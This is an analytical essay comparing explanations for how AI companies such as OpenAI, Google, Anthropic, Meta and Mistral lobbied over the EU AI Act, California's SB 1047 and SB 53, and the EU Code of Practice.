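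| OpenAI | Opposed strict duties, per Future of Life Institute | Opposed, per Axios | Signed, per MLex | Opposed, per *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*; no public stance, per Future of Life Institute |
| Google | Opposed, per Corporate Europe Observatory | Opposed, per Future of Life Institute | Signed, per *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* | Only through the trade group TechNet, which opposed it, per Future of Life Institute |
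| Microsoft | Sought lighter duties, per Corporate Europe Observatory | No position, per KQED | Signed, per *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* | |
| Anthropic | | Cautious support after amendments, per Axios | Signed, per *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* | Endorsed, per Anthropic |

The disagreement about OpenAI and SB 53 probably stems from different readings of a letter the company sent to Newsom. OpenAI urged California to "harmonize" with federal and global standards instead of adding its own requirements, which comes close to opposing a bill like SB 53.

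If we exclude the disputed entry, the entry that rests on a trade group, and Microsoft, 17 clear decisions remain. The economic explanation fits 10 of them. It does not fit OpenAI's and Google's decisions on both the EU draft and SB 1047, the two start-ups' signatures on the Code, or Meta's favorable comments about SB 53.

A simple rule, that companies resist a measure while lawmakers are negotiating it and accept it afterwards, does better. It gets 14 of the 17 decisions right, and fails only for Meta's refusal of the Code and Anthropic's support for the two Californian bills. It is easy to find a rule that fits after seeing the results, and the sample is small, with only six companies. Still, an economic explanation should predict the decisions better than a rule that ignores economics.

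### What the larger companies asked for in Brussels

In September 2022, before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page paper insisting that "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023). GPT-3 was then its main language model. Microsoft and Google had already told officials that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use, not on the developers of general-purpose systems. Aleph Alpha made nearly the same demand in its lobby papers a year later. Perrigo (2023) revealed OpenAI's lobbying in the TIME article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, six days after the Parliament adopted Article 28b.

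However, OpenAI did not reject every rule on models. Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* reports that the company encouraged lawmakers to treat foundation models as a separate category, which ended up with fewer requirements than high-risk systems. This fits the economic explanation slightly better than the table suggests. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned in 2023 that the company would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply, though he later withdrew the threat. OpenAI would hardly have talked about leaving if it had seen the rules as a burden on its rivals.

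Google set out its position in October 2023 in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. It wanted binding rules only for general-purpose systems in high-risk applications, and a code of practice for the developers of the most advanced models. It also opposed any threshold based on computing power. It pointed out that two models might take the same number of operations to train even though only one developer had checked its data and tested for safety. It cited the surprisingly good performance of Mistral 7B as evidence that size is a poor guide.

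The same paper recommends testing what a model can do, just as regulators crash-test cars instead of inspecting how the factory built them. The comparison is awkward for anyone who thinks that only uses can be regulated, because regulators crash-test a car before anybody knows where it will be driven. Google accepted tests of models in principle but resisted compulsory testing by outsiders "regardless of identified risk".

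In its paper, Google asked negotiators to reject the tier for general-purpose systems with a very large number of users. Corporate Europe Observatory writes that Google asked them to reject the planned tier for advanced foundation models, which is a different tier. For the most capable models, Google proposed the voluntary code, and if lawmakers insisted on a tier, it wanted them to define it by performance.

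Microsoft's requests changed during the negotiations. In March 2023 it wanted rules on applications. After the Parliament's vote, it praised the "more targeted approach" of Article 28b but asked negotiators to delete the references to independent experts and to exempt models that no one had put on the market. By 13 October it was asking negotiators to focus "only on the most capable category of models", days before the press reported that they were considering such a tier. Corporate Europe Observatory takes the timing as a sign that Microsoft had inside knowledge.

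The October request is hard to reconcile with the idea that leading companies want to burden the ones behind them. It would have put the duties on OpenAI, Microsoft's own partner, and spared Mistral. A company trying to use the law against small rivals would have defended Article 28b as it stood, because that article covered everyone.

### SB 1047 and Anthropic's change of position

In California, the warnings about compliance costs came largely from companies that could afford them. CalMatters (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI were among the opponents who argued that the costs would hurt the industry, particularly start-ups. But the bill exempted most small start-ups, as Wiener repeatedly pointed out. Google predicted that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and OpenAI feared that it would drive advanced research abroad. OpenAI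 had registered lobbyists working on the bill, according to Ghaffary (2024).

The positions that companies registered formally were milder than their letters. Google's was "Oppose Unless Amended", and Meta's was only "Concerns".

Anthropic provides the best evidence for the economic explanation, and even that evidence is ambiguous. In July 2024 the company said it could not support SB 1047 unless Wiener reduced "rigid, ambiguous, or burdensome rules". After the August amendments it wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* classes this as neutrality and says many people misread it as support. *SB 1047 our side of the story*, an account sympathetic to the bill, says Anthropic came out in favour. The letter falls between these two readings, and "cautious support" seems a fair description.

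IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* quotes a passage of the letter in which Anthropic called the bill "a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours" and went on to mention the importance of preventing catastrophic misuse. Anthropic was therefore weighing the cost of compliance against the danger it saw, and a reader can give either consideration more weight.

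Anthropic's later positions follow the same pattern. It endorsed SB 53, which mostly required what the company already did, but its head of policy, Jack Clark, criticised the original RAISE Act, which went further. A company that supports rules matching its own practices and opposes stricter ones may be protecting its lead. It may also have chosen those practices because it believes in them.

### Other motives

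#### Open weights

Meta's potential responsibility for what others do with its downloaded models explains its lobbying better than thin profit margins do. Meta objected to SB 1047, which could have made it responsible for modified copies of its models, and gave qualified support to SB 53, which did not. It also refused to sign the Code, which expects developers to monitor for incidents after release. Thin margins don't explain these positions, because Meta was not selling Llama.

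The explanation fits the other companies less well. OpenAI and Google kept their best models private and still opposed strict rules in Europe. Mistral released some of its models openly and signed the Code.

#### Industrial policy

National industrial policy explains how the French and German governments behaved in 2023 and why they were receptive to the start-ups, but not why American companies asked for much the same thing. It also leaves open what Mistral and Aleph Alpha wanted for themselves, since a company can appeal to national pride whatever its reasons for disliking a law.

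By autumn 2026 official policy and Mistral's interests had begun to diverge. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued in her State of the Union address that Europe could gain a great deal from AI without developing the most advanced models, and Mistral strongly disagreed.

#### Doubt about catastrophe

Mensch told investors and journalists in early 2024 that he saw no evidence of catastrophic danger from AI. According to a Fortune headline, he called other executives' obsession with AI outsmarting humans a "very religious" fascination. He was still playing down apocalyptic risks in October 2026, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). He has kept to this view while his account of the market changed, which suggests that he believes it.

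Doubt about catastrophe is a good reason to oppose testing models for bioweapons risks, but Article 28b was largely about duties such as summarising copyrighted training material and recording energy use, which that doubt gives no reason to oppose. Belief in the danger did not make companies welcome regulation either. Altman publicly asked for licences for the most powerful systems while OpenAI was opposing strict rules in Europe.

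#### Dislike of any rule

If the companies sincerely preferred rules on uses, they and their associations should have been friendlier to such rules when lawmakers proposed them, but their record is poor. Microsoft wanted makers of applications to decide for themselves whether a system was high-risk, and to show regulators the assessment only on request. In California, technology industry groups at first opposed two bills on AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or partners, although both bills regulated a particular use. They came round to the milder bill, SB 243, as an alternative to the stricter one and after winning "significant concessions", according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*.

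Model developers wanted the duties to fall further down the chain, but some of the companies there that sell applications did not want them either. Uber told the Commission that it was "problematic" to class all AI used in employment as high-risk, the category that covers the hiring tool. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, objected to the high-risk label for sorting people by biometric data.

Simple reluctance therefore explains the EU column of the table well. It also explains the tone of the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), which told legislators that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair SB 1047, even after months of amendments in the industry's favour. But it can't explain why companies facing the same rule behaved differently, as Mistral and Meta did over the Code, or OpenAI and Anthropic over SB 1047. Explaining those differences requires factors specific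 to each company.

### The charge that large laboratories want regulation

Mensch has argued for years that rules on technology favour the largest companies, and in 2026 he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of promoting such rules for that reason. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. If he is right, the large laboratories' support for regulation is as self-interested as the start-ups' resistance.

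Some evidence supports this explanation. On 16 May 2023 Altman asked the US Congress for an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away". A licence can keep newcomers out more effectively than a documentation duty. Google's October 2023 paper correctly noted that even a less capable model might be riskier if its developer released it in a way that let people remove its safety filters. This point was also convenient for Google, because Meta and Mistral were releasing models that way.

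In Anthropic's letter on SB 1047, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed among the bill's benefits an obligation to write safety protocols like those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which some other companies had not adopted, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Anthropic also praised SB 53 because it would "formalize practices" that it and many other leading developers already followed. A law that requires what a company already does burdens that company less than its less careful rivals.

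The evidence against the charge is stronger, at least in California. Some opponents called SB 1047 an attempt by the big companies to capture regulation, but three of the biggest opposed it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was a relative newcomer, supported it. In August 2025 OpenAI, Meta and Google were preparing to lobby the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating AI at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). Anthropic favoured regulation, but it praised SB 53 for focusing on large companies, which counts against the idea that it wanted to burden small ones.

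Two versions of the charge remain plausible. First, OpenAI may have opposed SB 1047 because it was a state bill, and might welcome the same duties in a federal law. *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* asked the company in 2024 whether it would support an identical federal law. Second, a law with a high threshold could still remove one important competitor, the free model. Anthropic keeps its weights private and would have gained if SB 1047 had frightened Meta into doing the same. There is no sign that this was Anthropic's motive, and the August amendments, which it helped to shape, were partly a concession to open-source developers.

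So Mensch's general claim about "the big players" does not match the large laboratories' lobbying. It is more plausible for particular proposals, such as Altman's proposal for a licence.

### Mistral and the frontier in 2026

The economic explanation also assumes that Mistral expected its product to become a commodity, but its 2023 memo to investors predicted nearly the opposite. That December, Mensch described the battle over rules on models as one for "the neutrality of the technology", a principle unrelated to margins. The commodity view appears in his interviews from 2024 on. As late as January 2026, he was the guest on Big Technology Podcast's *Who Wins if AI Models Commoditize?* (2026), about what the business would look like if all the leading models performed equally well.

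Later that year he spoke quite differently. French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers* reports that he told the French parliamentary inquiry in May that a business cannot reach scale without volume and margin, and that this was why he wanted Europe to begin with AI. In July he warned businesses that the providers of closed models were gaining "immense leverage" over them. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Mistral CEO* that this argument conveniently led to Mistral's own products. The argument is also hard to reconcile with a pure commodity view, because a supplier has little leverage over a customer who can switch within days.

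On 6 October, Mistral released a new flagship, Mistral Large 4, which it described as the strongest open-weight model outside China (Euronews, *What to know about Mistral's ML4 as it bets on EU sovereignty*, 2026). *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial* (Saillofest, 2026) ranked France third in the world for the capability of its models, behind the United States and China. Mensch had already told CNBC that the American lead was "not extremely large" and that Mistral's next generation of models would close much of it. Mistral was raising money to train "bigger and more powerful models".

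In an essay on 15 October, "Build or surrender", he argued that it would be "a fundamental mistake" for Europe to leave the most advanced models to America and China, because the owner of a closed model decides its price, how it may be used and which versions remain available. Five days later he warned that Europe would get "leftovers" if it did so, and that building applications on foreign models would give it a trade problem. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mistral planned to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year and raise more capital.

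In 2023 Mensch had compared models to a programming language, and countries don't worry about trade deficits in programming languages. He could correctly answer that where to regulate and where to invest are separate questions. A government can reasonably subsidise steelmaking and regulate bridges. But if the value lies in applications and models are interchangeable, Europe loses little by importing models, which is roughly von der Leyen's argument.

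One of Mistral's customers seems to have treated AI models as a commodity. Huxiu's *造，还是投降？* ("Build, or surrender?", 2026) reports that an unnamed company replaced Mistral with three Chinese open models, running on European servers, and halved its costs. The story is second-hand, but it illustrates the risk that customers will leave a seller of interchangeable models for a cheaper alternative.

Mensch's statements are easier to reconcile if quality and control are separate selling points. Two models can perform equally well even if a foreign government can switch off only one of them. *Europe's AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Mistral's promise of independence became more attractive after Washington cut off access to a leading American model in the summer of 2026, but that Mistral relies on American technology to pursue that independence.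 Mistral may therefore expect competing models to perform similarly and still hope to charge more as a European supplier.

On the available evidence, the description "a company that expects commoditization" fits Mistral best between early 2024 and early 2026. It fits poorly in 2023, when Mistral lobbied, and is doubtful now that Mistral wants to reach the frontier. It fits Aleph Alpha only from 2024, when Andrulis gave up on language models as a business. It fits Meta throughout, but Meta helped to make models cheap and did not suffer from it.

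### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Mistral's and Aleph Alpha's internal forecasts from 2023 would be the most useful evidence. If the two start-ups expected healthy margins on models, the economic explanation is wrong about them. A forecast of thin margins would not be enough without evidence that it influenced the lobbying, such as a memo comparing expected profits with the cost of Article 28b. Mistral's unpublished requests to the French government might contain such a comparison.

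Companies' reactions to publicly funded testing would also help show why they object to the rules. If the Commission offered to test every new model at public expense, a company worried about margins should drop most of its objections. A company that releases open weights would still worry that a bad result could block a release, and one that simply dislikes supervision would keep objecting.

Mistral Large 4 may provide a test of why Meta refused to sign the Code, even without a new law. If the model exceeds the compute threshold, Mistral will have to assess and reduce its systemic risks even though anyone can download and alter it. Meta avoided committing itself to this by not signing. If Mistral then complains about the safety chapter or withdraws its signature, open weights will look like the better explanation for Meta's refusal as well. If Mistral complies without much trouble, Meta's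 reasons were probably more specific to Meta.

The best test of the charge that large laboratories lobby to shut out competitors is a bill with no exemption for small developers. A company with that aim would support the bill, while one mainly worried about catastrophe would have no reason to include models too weak to cause one. New state laws add further cases, such as Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. Terms.Law (2026) described Anthropic's and OpenAI's rival spending on state politics as rational bets from different market positions. If that is right, the companies' policy positions should change when their market shares do, even if their views about the dangers of AI stay the same.
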